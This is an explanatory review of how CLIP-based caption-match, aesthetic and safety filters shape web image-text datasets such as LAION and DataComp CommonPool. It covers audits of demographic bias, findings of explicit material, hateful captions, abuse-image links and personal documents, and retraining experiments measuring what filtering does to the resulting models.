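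This is good evidence that CLIP itself contributes to unequal pass rates. A stove or toothbrush in a poor household may look unlike those in most web photographs, in which case a correct label would score low. The size of the effect in a real dataset is harder to predict, because alt text is usually more varied than a plain object label.

In 2021, OpenAI tested how often CLIP gave photographs of people crime-related or non-human labels, which is less directly related to filtering. According to VentureBeat's *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model*, the researchers used 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age, and added labels such as "animal" and "thief" to the ordinary ones. CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9 percent of all the photographs and to about 14 percent of those of Black people. People aged 20 or younger had the next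 highest rate. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5 percent of the men and 9.8 percent of the women.

The evaluation tested which of several labels scored highest for a picture, while a caption-match filter tests whether the picture's own caption scores high enough. The errors in the evaluation therefore do not mean that the filter discards more pictures of Black people. A picture can score too high for an insulting label and still score well for an accurate one, and in CommonPool the Black-imputed images had the highest pass rate. The risk is that a racist caption may pass the filter because CLIP gives it a high match score.

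CLIP most likely acquired these tendencies from its training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of the first large LAION dataset, says that nearly all earlier research reached this conclusion. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compared 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of training dataset predicted bias better than any other design choice. Hong and colleagues suspect that the filter in effect selects images and text similar to CLIP's training data, keeping whatever was common there, but they cannot confirm this without seeing that data.

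*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a method in which a model repeatedly selects its own training data. The paper acknowledges a similar concern, that such a model tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned. To counter this, the method mixes other data back in, and the paper suggests filtering different subgroups to different degrees.

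### What the safety filters removed first

The audit of CommonPool does not count what DataComp's filters for unsafe text and images had already removed. This may affect the gender figures. The image filter was a retrained version of LAION's NSFW detector, and Leu and colleagues found that the original detector flagged about 19 percent of harmless web pictures of women and 1 percent of those of men. If a filter removed pictures at those rates from a pool with equal numbers of each, men would outnumber women by 22 percent before caption matching began. DataComp's detector used different settings, including a much lower cut-off, so its effect could be smaller or larger. Still, the image filter may have produced some of the 42.1 percent surplus of men that Hong and colleagues took as their starting point.

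Leu and colleagues used human labels for gender and skin tone, and for age in the web images, which was an advantage over the CommonPool auditors' reliance on software. They also tested a third classifier, an ordinary image network that does not use CLIP, and it also flagged women more often than men. When they mapped which parts of a picture contributed most to a false alarm, women's faces stood out for all three classifiers. The bias is therefore not limited to CLIP's embeddings. It may come from NSFW classifiers' training data, if most of the explicit pictures in it show women.

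Riccio and colleagues tested three classifiers on pictures from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art. Two of them wrongly flagged significantly more nudes of women than of men.

### Filtering by beauty

Many developers also apply a CLIP-based filter that selects attractive pictures. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small network that uses a picture's CLIP embedding to predict the score people would give its appearance. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions that scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on them. About 625,000 of these images, or 1 in 1,900, score at least 6.5, a cut-off researchers commonly use for high-quality pictures.

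Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared the captions above and below 6.5. For each identity keyword, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of a ratio of pass rates:

$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{\text{pass rate of captions with the keyword}}{\text{pass rate of all captions}}$$

A PMI above 0 means that the filter keeps captions with the word more often than average. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value. Words for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims had negative values, while words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had positive ones. The aesthetic filter resembles the caption-match filter on LGBTQ+ words but differs from it on "Christian".

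These PMI values are based on very different numbers of captions. "White" and the forms of "Latino" have the same PMI, −0.95, but "white" appears in 9,617 of the top captions and the forms of "Latino" in 26. Taylor and colleagues found "gay" in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "nonbinary" in none. Any comparison of races by keyword is doubtful because, as they point out, writers tend to treat being White as the default and rarely mention it in captions.

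The researchers then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York:

| Department | Images | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 |
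| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art. The table is at least as strong evidence that it favours paintings and other flat pictures. European sculpture and decorative objects score almost as low as Egyptian or African art, and departments that consist mostly of objects are unlikely to score highly wherever the objects come from. The predictor also favours a narrow range of paintings. In a second collection, from WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès scored at least 6.5, compared with 1 of 762 by Picasso. The team found that the ratings LAION used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

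Counts like these have the same weakness as the counts for CommonPool, because the groups differ in much besides the people they show. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, avoided this problem by changing only skin tone. Starting with 210 photographs of real faces and 54 computer-generated faces, Xu lightened or darkened the skin in small steps and recorded how the predictor's score changed.

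On the generated faces, darker skin raised the score and lighter skin lowered it. On the real faces, both darkening and lightening the skin lowered the score, with a slight preference for lighter skin. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the score by a similar amount, so the editing itself seems to matter more than any particular skin tone. An audit that used only generated faces would have reported a strong preference for darker skin that does not appear in the real photographs.

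The experiment varies only lightness, which Xu notes does not reproduce a change of perceived race, since that also involves hair and facial features. The predictor also does not take captions as input. Hong and colleagues left to future work a comparable experiment on the caption-match filter that would change only the person's group.

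## Searches for harmful material that passed the filters

Researchers have searched filtered datasets for pornography, hateful captions, images of child abuse and private documents, and have found some of each. They searched because pass rates do not show whether a particular kind of harmful material got through a filter.

### Explicit material in LAION-400M

Soon after LAION released LAION-400M in 2021, people using its public search tool complained that innocent queries returned pornographic and violent pictures. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched for ordinary words, such as those for nationalities and family members, and got pictures that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some showed rape, and others were faked pictures of female celebrities.

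The tool may have favoured such pictures, so the researchers also searched the captions of all 414 million pairs. They found every pair whose caption contained one of three ordinary words, then counted how many also had a sexual word in the caption or web address. The shares for the three words were 34, 16 and 28 percent, about 25,000 pairs in all. LAION's word-list filter had tagged only 5 percent of these pairs "NSFW", with 35 percent "UNSURE" and 59 percent "UNLIKELY".

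Birhane and colleagues concluded that the tags were unreliable. LAION's own hand check supports that, but this count probably overstates how unreliable they were. Some of the sexual words have innocent uses, and the program seems to have matched strings of letters rather than whole words. If so, one of the sexual words would also have matched "photo" and "hotel". The tags also describe only the picture, and the researchers found many harmless pictures with obscene captions.

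Searching by hand is slow, and the researchers describe nausea and headaches from looking through the results. Meanwhile, LAION had estimated that every $5,000 in donations would add at least another billion image-text pairs.

### When an insulting caption scores higher

The same paper argues that a caption-match filter can score a degrading caption higher than a neutral one. The researchers wrote two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP scored the caption calling her an astronaut at 0.28 and the one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit at 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold was 0.3, so its filter would have discarded the first and kept the second.

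The researchers blame gender bias in CLIP for the second caption's higher score, but the captions differ in other ways. Only the second mentions her smile and orange suit, which are visible in the picture and could have raised its score. A cleaner test would have changed only the word "astronaut".

In the other example, an official portrait of Barack Obama scored below 0.3 with a caption calling him a former president, and above 0.3 with one repeating the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya. This result is harder to dismiss because nothing in the portrait shows where he was born. CLIP may have learned the association from websites that published the theory alongside his picture. The false caption is also more specific to Obama, since "former president" fits dozens of men.

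These examples show that the filter can keep a false or insulting caption and reject an accurate one, but not how often it does so, because the researchers wrote the captions themselves. The researchers say they wanted to show how easy such examples were to produce.

### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

In 2023, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION’s Den*, measured how common hateful captions were in LAION-400M and in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They used pysentimiento, a language tool trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each text three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The "hate content rate" is the percentage of captions that exceed a threshold t on at least one of the three:

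$$\text{HCR}(t)=100\times\frac{\text{captions with any score above }t}{\text{captions checked}}$$

The researchers checked 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions checked | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate content rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95 percent range | 0.292–0.304% | 0.341–0.347% |

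At these rates, LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million such captions and LAION-2B-en about 8 million. The paper reports a 12 percent increase in the rate, a conservative figure calculated from the top of the first range and the bottom of the second. The central estimates differ by 15 percent.

The difference is too large and too consistent across files to be due to chance. The paper attributes it to scale, but LAION had also lowered its caption-match threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, which Birhane and colleagues suggest as one possible cause. Another possible cause is that LAION drew on worse parts of the web archive as it expanded. Two datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

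The rates depend heavily on pysentimiento's accuracy. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to "illegal immigrants", which some readers would call hostile politics rather than hate speech. If the tool wrongly flagged 2 in every 1,000 harmless captions, about two thirds of its flags in LAION-400M would be wrong. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable, since the same tool checked both.

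The researchers then examined which pictures LAION's image-based NSFW detector would remove. Among pictures scoring at least 0.5, 6.25 percent had captions that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful, compared with 0.24 percent of the rest. But the detector flags only about 3 percent of LAION-2B-en. In 100,000 pairs, about 190 hateful captions would accompany flagged pictures and 230 would accompany the others, so deleting every flagged picture would leave more than half of the hateful captions in place.

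The paper calls the 0.5 cut-off conservative, although DataComp used a stricter 0.1. A lower cut-off would remove more, but some of the worst captions, including descriptions of sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures. An accurate image filter would not remove those. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering images and text together.

### Known abuse images in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported a total of 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

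The study compared images with lists of known abuse material. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse content. They reported matches to child-protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. The 1,008 validated instances are therefore firm evidence, but the other 2,218 may include some mistakes.

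Even the larger figure probably leaves out many abuse images. According to IT World Canada, the report calls its result a "significant undercount" and gives four reasons:

- lists of known material are incomplete
- some of the images had disappeared from the web
- the researchers had no access to the original images LAION had processed
- classifiers of "unsafe" content have limited accuracy

Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed Thiel about how many more abuse images the dataset had contained than the team found. About 30 percent of the links the team checked no longer worked. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as other pictures, the original dataset would have contained 43 percent more of them than the part still online. Thiel expected them to disappear faster, and his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what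 the team had found.

The study also cannot give a miss rate for LAION's filters, which would be

$$\frac{\text{abuse images that passed}}{\text{abuse images that passed}+\text{abuse images removed}}$$

The search gives a minimum for the number of abuse images that passed LAION's filters, but nobody knows how many the filters removed, so the share they missed is unknown. Even a complete count of discarded pictures would not show how many were abuse images, because the filters also discarded many harmless ones. For example, if 2,000 abuse images passed, the filters missed half if they had removed another 2,000, but 1 percent if they had removed 198,000.

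Measuring a detector's miss rate requires images whose contents are already known. For related tasks, researchers can do this without using illegal images. Cretu (2025) examined methods for the broader safeguard of removing every picture of a child from a dataset and found that current detectors cannot do it.

### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION stressed that the datasets contained only links, and invited the Stanford researchers to help improve its filters. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable because earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner. But Thiel told Hendrix that the project began after someone outside Stanford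 had reported problematic content and could not get anyone to act.

In August 2024, LAION published a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, which it had cleaned with lists of hashes. It had already computed hashes for the pictures in LAION-5B, so it could compare them without opening any. LAION reports these matches:

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
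| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links appeared on more than one list, and LAION removed 2,236 in total. At least 500 of those were not on Stanford's list, so the Stanford study had missed some harmful material.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes claims that the dataset linked to many thousands of abuse images. But the figure is an upper bound only on the links that still worked and led to images on these lists. The dataset could have linked to more abuse images, because the lists cover only images that somebody has already found.

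The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of what they missed. About 36 percent of the links on Stanford's list also matched the Canadian Centre's. If the Canadian Centre's list covered the same share of all the abuse images in LAION-5B, its 1,129 matches would imply a total of about 3,100. That estimate is probably too low, because Stanford relied on the Canadian Centre's information, which makes the two lists overlap more than independent ones would.

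Before the dataset was released, LAION's own NSFW detector had scored most of the matched images above 0.99, marking them as explicit. LAION kept them because its policy was to tag explicit images rather than remove them, and its separate checks for images of minors had failed to catch them.

LAION's NSFW score cut-offs removed far more pairs. The standard version of the revised dataset leaves out about 65 million pairs, or 1.1 percent of the original, and the "safe" version leaves out 176 million, or 3 percent. These removals also hid which of the deleted links led to abuse material. Thiel had warned that deleting only those links would publish a guide to the material.

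LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. It concluded that current filters alone cannot guarantee protection from CSAM in datasets of this size, and recommended that dataset builders obtain lists from child-protection organisations.

### Explicit text in CommonPool

DataComp's CommonPool had already been filtered for unsafe text and images when Hong and colleagues checked it as part of their audit of caption matching. Among roughly 400,000 pairs whose websites Cloudflare had categorised, 4,104 came from sites in its NSFW category, which includes extremism and violence as well as pornography. Hong and colleagues read the captions of those 4,104 pairs and found 211 with sexually explicit text, 11 of which also passed the caption-match filter.

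Five of the explicit captions had words that suggested minors. The auditors chose not to look at the pictures.

CommonPool is 32,000 times the size of the sample, so the auditors scaled up their counts. Their 95 percent ranges are too narrow:

| | Found | Estimate for CommonPool | Published range | Recalculated 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit text | 211 | 6.8 million | 6.3–7.2 million | 5.9–7.7 million |
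| Explicit text that passed caption matching | 11 | 350,000 | 250,000–450,000 | 180,000–630,000 |

A count of n rare items typically varies by about √n from one random sample to another. For a count of 211, √n is about 14.5, and a 95 percent range should extend roughly twice that far in each direction. The published ranges extend only √n in each direction, which gives about 68 percent confidence. The uncertainty is even larger because the auditors sampled whole websites, and a few sites with many explicit captions could change the result considerably.

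These estimates are too low because the auditors read only English text from websites that Cloudflare had already labelled NSFW, and did not examine the images.

Only 5 percent of the explicit captions passed the match filter, compared with 30 percent of CommonPool as a whole. This is probably because DataComp had already removed most of the explicit pictures, so many of the remaining explicit captions belonged to pictures that did not match them. The low rate is therefore consistent with the earlier point that explicit pictures with accurate captions can pass.

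### Passports, résumés and faces

No CLIP-based filter in these pipelines was designed to find private information. DataComp relied on face-blurring software to protect the people in its images. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the 12.8 million pairs in the small version of CommonPool, one thousandth of the full dataset. They used software to read the text in pictures and flag possible personal details, then checked the relevant results by hand.

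They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and documents with US social security numbers. Some of the documents belonged to children. They also found 805 legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found a person online who matched on at least three details, such as job title, city or graduation year. From those 168, they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. If all 805 were genuine, the estimate would be about 800,000.

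To test the face blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random pictures. It found faces in 1,445 pictures where DataComp's tool had found none. They checked these by hand and confirmed human faces in 854, while the rest were drawings or false alarms. This implies the full dataset has between 100 and 119 million pictures with faces that DataComp's tool missed, though most of the faces are tiny, covering less than 400 pixels. Faces that both detectors missed would add to the total.

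The audit covers CommonPool before caption matching, so it does not show how many of these documents would remain in a filtered training set. A passport photograph labelled "passport" could well pass the filter, because the caption matches the image. By April 2025, 21 percent of the links in CommonPool's small version no longer worked for the auditors. Developers who downloaded the images earlier may have trained on documents that nobody can now find by searching the dataset.

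### Abuse images in a detector's training data

The datasets used to build safety filters can have the same problem. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, a 2025 announcement by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, describes a check of the images used to build NudeNet, the nudity detector that many studies use alongside Q16. Among more than 700,000 images, the centre found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be abuse images or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims it described as identified or known.

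That is about one image in every 1,000, compared with one matched link in every 2.6 million in LAION-5B. The difference is unsurprising because a collection for training a nudity detector has far more explicit pictures than an ordinary sample of the web. Other detectors trained on explicit pictures from the web, including LAION's, carry the same risk.

The collection had been available for download since 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a detector trained on it. In a sample of 50 of these works, 13 used the images and 29 used the detector. The centre had the images removed from the site that distributed them. It searched only for abuse images it already had on record, so its count of abuse images is also a minimum.

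### Why lists and similarity scores miss different pictures

Matching against a list of hashes produces very few false alarms, but the ordinary hashes that LAION used miss altered copies as well as new pictures. Only 1,714 of Stanford's 3,114 hashes matched, possibly because websites had resized or re-saved some of the pictures between the time LAION processed them and the time Stanford did.

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes by recording only the rough pattern of a picture. Aubin and colleagues used one to remove duplicates from MONET, their open dataset. The hash shrinks each picture to a 32-by-32 grey version and reduces its pattern of light and dark to 64 ones and zeros. Two pictures count as copies if few of these digits differ. The hash matched copies that had been resized or compressed but missed cropped and mirrored ones. It also wrongly matched unrelated pictures with similar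 layouts, such as a bee and a coffee mug, each on a plain background.

The team therefore added a network trained to recognise altered copies by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It caught cropped and mirrored copies but made different mistakes. Two bar charts with the same design but different data scored 0.92, above the 0.75 cut-off for duplicates.

An unsafe-image filter based on CLIP detects similar content rather than altered copies. It can therefore flag an unreported abuse image, but it can also miss a known one that scores below the threshold. Some distinctions are also hard to see in a picture. Thiel told Hendrix that being under age is a legal concept, which such a model does not really learn.

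Similarity scores also produce far more false alarms than list matching. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a filter would flag nearly 6 million harmless pictures in LAION-5B. For the standard version of Re-LAION-5B, list matching removed 2,236 links, while filtering for high NSFW scores combined with suspicious captions removed roughly 65 million pairs, an unknown number of which contained abuse images.

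Each method can therefore catch some of what the other misses, and Aubin and colleagues used both. They kept only the LAION images that were also in the "safe" version of Re-LAION-5B, then ran three other NSFW detectors on their combined collection of about 120 million images. The detectors removed another 1.19 million, many of them only mildly explicit or not clearly unsafe.

As a final check, the team took a small set of NSFW pictures and inspected the 100 images with the most similar embeddings. They found nothing harmful and took this as evidence that their filters worked. But the check covered very few images, and it would have missed any harmful picture whose embedding was not close to those of the NSFW examples.

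## Training experiments: what filtered data does to the resulting model

Counts and searches show what a filter kept, but not how much the filtering changes a model trained on that data. Researchers measure this by training the same model twice, changing only the data, and comparing the two versions.

### OpenAI's two image generators

In 2022, while preparing its image generator DALL·E 2 for wider use, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. To check the effect, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it.

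The filtering also strengthened a gender bias in the model. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model made more pictures of men than of women, and the filtered model made almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. It suspected that this happened because the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

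These averages are too small to explain the "ceo" result by themselves. If 70 of every 100 pictures of chief executives showed men, removing 6 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women would raise the male share only to 72 percent. Either the filters removed far more women from business pictures than from the dataset as a whole, or the generator amplified a small imbalance. OpenAI gives no count of the generated pictures, so we can't tell which from its post.

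The experiment is evidence about filtering in general rather than CLIP scores, because OpenAI built its own image classifiers, starting from a few hundred examples per category. It then had people label pictures the classifiers flagged and others similar to those they tended to miss. It set the thresholds to catch as much unwanted content as possible, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of those pictures broke no rule. LAION's CLIP-based detector could well have a similar side effect, since it flags far more harmless pictures of women than of men.

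### Repairing the imbalance with weights

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its post gives the example of a filter that removes 75 percent of the dogs and 50 percent of the cats from a dataset that was half dogs and half cats, leaving one third dogs and two thirds cats. Doubling the training loss for every dog has the same effect as showing each dog twice, which restores the balance.

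Real datasets have no such tidy categories, so OpenAI estimated a weight for each picture x:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

The two probabilities come from a classifier trained on equal numbers of pictures from both datasets to predict which dataset each came from. If it gives a picture an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so the classifier should give a dog a 60 percent chance, for a weight of 1.5. It should give a cat a 43 percent chance, for a weight of 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

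OpenAI wanted a classifier that was not too powerful, and used a linear probe on a small CLIP model. A perfect classifier's probabilities would give every surviving picture the same weight, making the method useless, because filtering slightly increases each picture's share of the dataset by the same factor. A weaker classifier recognises only broad kinds of picture, so it gives more weight to the kinds that lost the largest proportion of their pictures to the filter.

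OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had found a problem, the model's images became much more like those of the unfiltered model. In the weighted data, "woman" was about 1 percent less frequent than before filtering, and "man" was about 1 percent more frequent. OpenAI's post lists the two figures in a confusing order, so this reading follows The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*.

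The 1 percent figures describe the data, so the only evidence about the repaired model is OpenAI's description of its pictures. Even a perfect repair would only bring back the unfiltered model, which already produced more pictures of men than of women for "a ceo". Reweighting the data also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

### The filters for DALL·E 3

OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and, it reports, reduced the model's bias against generating women. The card does not compare models trained with the old and new filters. In early tests, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to be white, young and female, but the filters may have had little to do with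 this, because so much else had changed since GLIDE.

DALL·E 3 also has a CLIP-based output filter for "racy" images. A small network takes the embedding from an unchanged CLIP image encoder and produces a safety score, much as LAION's detector does. OpenAI first labelled the training images by whether their prompts were unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produced safe images, so it relabelled them with the help of a Microsoft image-moderation service. It also pasted racy images onto harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area, and made similar composites from harmless images alone so that the network could not simply learn to detect pasting.

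OpenAI tested each version on 64 difficult racy images, many with only a small offensive area, and measured false positives on a separate set:

| Version of the filter | Difficult images caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Cleaned labels | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Composite pictures added | 64.1% | 10.4% |
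| Three overlapping crops of each image | 78.1% | 10.4% |

The first version caught one of the 64 images, and the last caught 50. Every version used the same CLIP encoder, so much of the early failure came from poor training labels rather than missing information in the embeddings. The test exaggerates the improvement if OpenAI chose the 64 images because an early version had missed them. On a set from DALL·E 3's first trial users, the catch rate rose from 73.5 to 93.9 percent.

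### DataComp's comparison of filters

DataComp's contest applies the same method to many filters. Its training code shows every model the same number of examples. At the largest scale this is 12.8 billion, so a model trained on 3.8 billion pairs sees each of them a little over three times. Gadre and colleagues report these results at that scale:

| Training data | Pairs (billions) | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval score | Average over 38 tasks |
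|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 12.8 | 72.3% | 0.569 | 0.621 |
| LAION's recipe | 1.3 | 75.5% | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| Top 30 percent by CLIP score | 3.8 | 76.4% | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| Top 30 percent that also resemble ImageNet | 1.4 | 79.2% | 0.608 | 0.663 |

Smaller training sets produced better models when they were filtered, but not when they were chosen at random. At the next scale down, a model trained on a random quarter of the pool reached 44.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the 45.9 percent for the whole pool. Two filters that did not use CLIP also helped. Simple rules about caption language, caption length and image size raised accuracy to 51.6 percent, and keeping only English captions that named things in ImageNet's categories raised it to 56.1 percent. Keeping the top 30 percent by CLIP score raised it to 57.8 percent. Because the training code was identical, these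 results are direct evidence that filtering by how well captions match images improves accuracy on these tasks.

The best filter depends on the scale. With a pool of 12.8 million pairs, the combined filter in the last row did worse than the CLIP score alone (0.144 against 0.173 on average), and LAION's recipe did no better than not filtering. A single training run takes about 4 GPU hours at the smallest scale and 40,000 at the largest, so few researchers can check whether small-scale results hold at large scale.

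The 38 tasks mostly test recognition and how well the model matches photographs to English captions, and they favour some filters by design. The filter in the last row beats filtering by CLIP score alone by 2.8 points on ImageNet but by only 1.3 on the 38-task average. Two of the tasks, Dollar Street and GeoDE, use photographs of household objects from many countries and score the model on the income group or region where it does worst. They make up about a twentieth of the average. No task tests languages other than English or checks for insulting labels.

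DataComp also cannot show how its safety filters affected the models, because it removed unsafe text and images before the contest began. It did test face blurring. With one CLIP-based filter, models trained on blurred pictures had an average score of 0.298, compared with 0.301 for models trained on unblurred pictures.

### Why a better CLIP model can be a worse filter

Fang and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Filtering Networks* that replacing OpenAI's CLIP with a more accurate model does not always improve filtering. A model with about 30 percent lower ImageNet performance than OpenAI's CLIP could be just as good at choosing training data.

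The quality of the filtered dataset depended on the filtering model's own training data. As Fang and colleagues mixed more unfiltered pairs into that data, the model's ImageNet accuracy fell gradually, but its usefulness as a filter dropped at once. With even a small portion of unfiltered training data, it selected a dataset only slightly better than an unfiltered one. A possible reason is that a model trained on mismatched captions learns to give such captions high scores, which makes it worse at rejecting them even if it can still recognise the objects in an image.

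*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) describes a similar result from a DataComp entry that scored a mirrored copy of each picture, which produced a dataset with fewer images of text. A larger and more accurate CLIP-style model did no better than ViT-L/14 at scoring the mirrored pictures. This result is weaker than that of Fang and colleagues because the larger model had not trained on mirrored pictures, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

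"Better" in both papers means that the filter led to a more accurate model. Neither tested whether a more accurate CLIP model is better at finding unsafe pictures.

### What filtering costs outside Western photographs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, isolated the effect of a CLIP filter on cultural diversity. From a pool of 100 billion web pairs, the Google DeepMind team made three training sets of 5 billion. One was a random sample of English pairs, and another held English pairs that ViT-L/14 had selected. For the third, the team trained its own model to separate matching captions from mismatched ones. It then trained the same model on each set. These are the error rates after 30 billion examples:

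| Tests | Random English | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western-centred tasks | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Cultural diversity, all six tests | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| – naming objects and landmarks | 33.3% | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| – guessing where a photograph comes from | 65.7% | 74.9% | 81.9% |

The CLIP filter slightly improved performance on standard tasks but reduced it by more on the others. The extra errors do not come from discarding other languages, since both the random sample and the CLIP-filtered set were in English, or from a peculiarity of CLIP alone, since the other filter did even worse.

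Filtering mostly hurt the model's ability to guess a photograph's country or region from a few labelled examples. Errors in naming things rose by less than two points. A caption such as "kitchen" can fit a picture well without mentioning anything local, so a filter that selects close matches may favour generic pictures and captions over ones that indicate a place. The experiment did not test this explanation.

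The loss on cultural diversity also grew with training. After 1 billion examples, the model trained on CLIP-filtered data was 3.4 points better than the unfiltered one on Western-centred tasks and 0.8 points worse on cultural diversity. After 30 billion, its lead on Western-centred tasks had shrunk to 1.1 points, and its deficit on cultural diversity had grown to 5.5. Filtering is therefore much more attractive for a short training run than for a long one.

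### Where retrained models depart from the counts

It is tempting to predict a model's bias from the make-up of its training data. The retraining results contradict some of the obvious predictions.

Wang and colleagues had models label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female" and measured how far the split was from even. The gap was 31 points for the model trained on random English pairs and 14 points for the one trained on CLIP-filtered data, and it was smaller for the filtered model at all five reported stages of training. Caption-match filtering increased the surplus of male faces in CommonPool, but this result suggests that a surplus of men in the data need not make this kind of bias worse. It does not refute the CommonPool count, which came from a different pool, and the test measures a default label, not how well a model recognises women.

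In the retrained models, the CLIP filter raised the error rate by 0.8 points for the lowest income bracket and by 3.4 points for the highest. This result also contradicts the prediction based on CLIP's scores, which are lower for photographs from poorer homes and so suggested that filtering would harm accuracy most there. The model still misidentified 68 percent of objects from the poorest homes and 38 percent from the richest, but the filter had not widened that gap. Keeping only English captions does widen it. In *No Filter*, dropping that restriction improved accuracy on all four tests of cultural diversity but lowered it on standard Western ones.

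A third prediction is that a model trained on pairs chosen by CLIP will copy CLIP's mistakes, but a model trained on DataComp-1B showed a different pattern of errors. OpenAI's CLIP had given non-human labels to about 14 percent of photographs of Black people. When Gadre and colleagues repeated the test on the same collection of faces, the DataComp-1B model gave almost no such labels to any group, but it gave crime-related labels to 24 percent of White faces and 4 percent of Black ones. DataComp had blurred most faces in its training pictures, which may have affected both results.

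### Racial classification as datasets grow

Several studies have compared models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on the larger LAION-2B-en. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that models classified people, particularly Black men, in racist and dehumanising ways, and that this became worse with the larger dataset. Some models failed to match photographs of faces with the description "a photo of a human being".

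Other work complicates this finding. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* summarises a 2024 study of 14 CLIP-style models, in which training on the larger dataset made some of the smaller models less likely to produce harmful classifications. It also describes a comparison in which the larger dataset doubled the models' gender skew and significantly increased their race skew.

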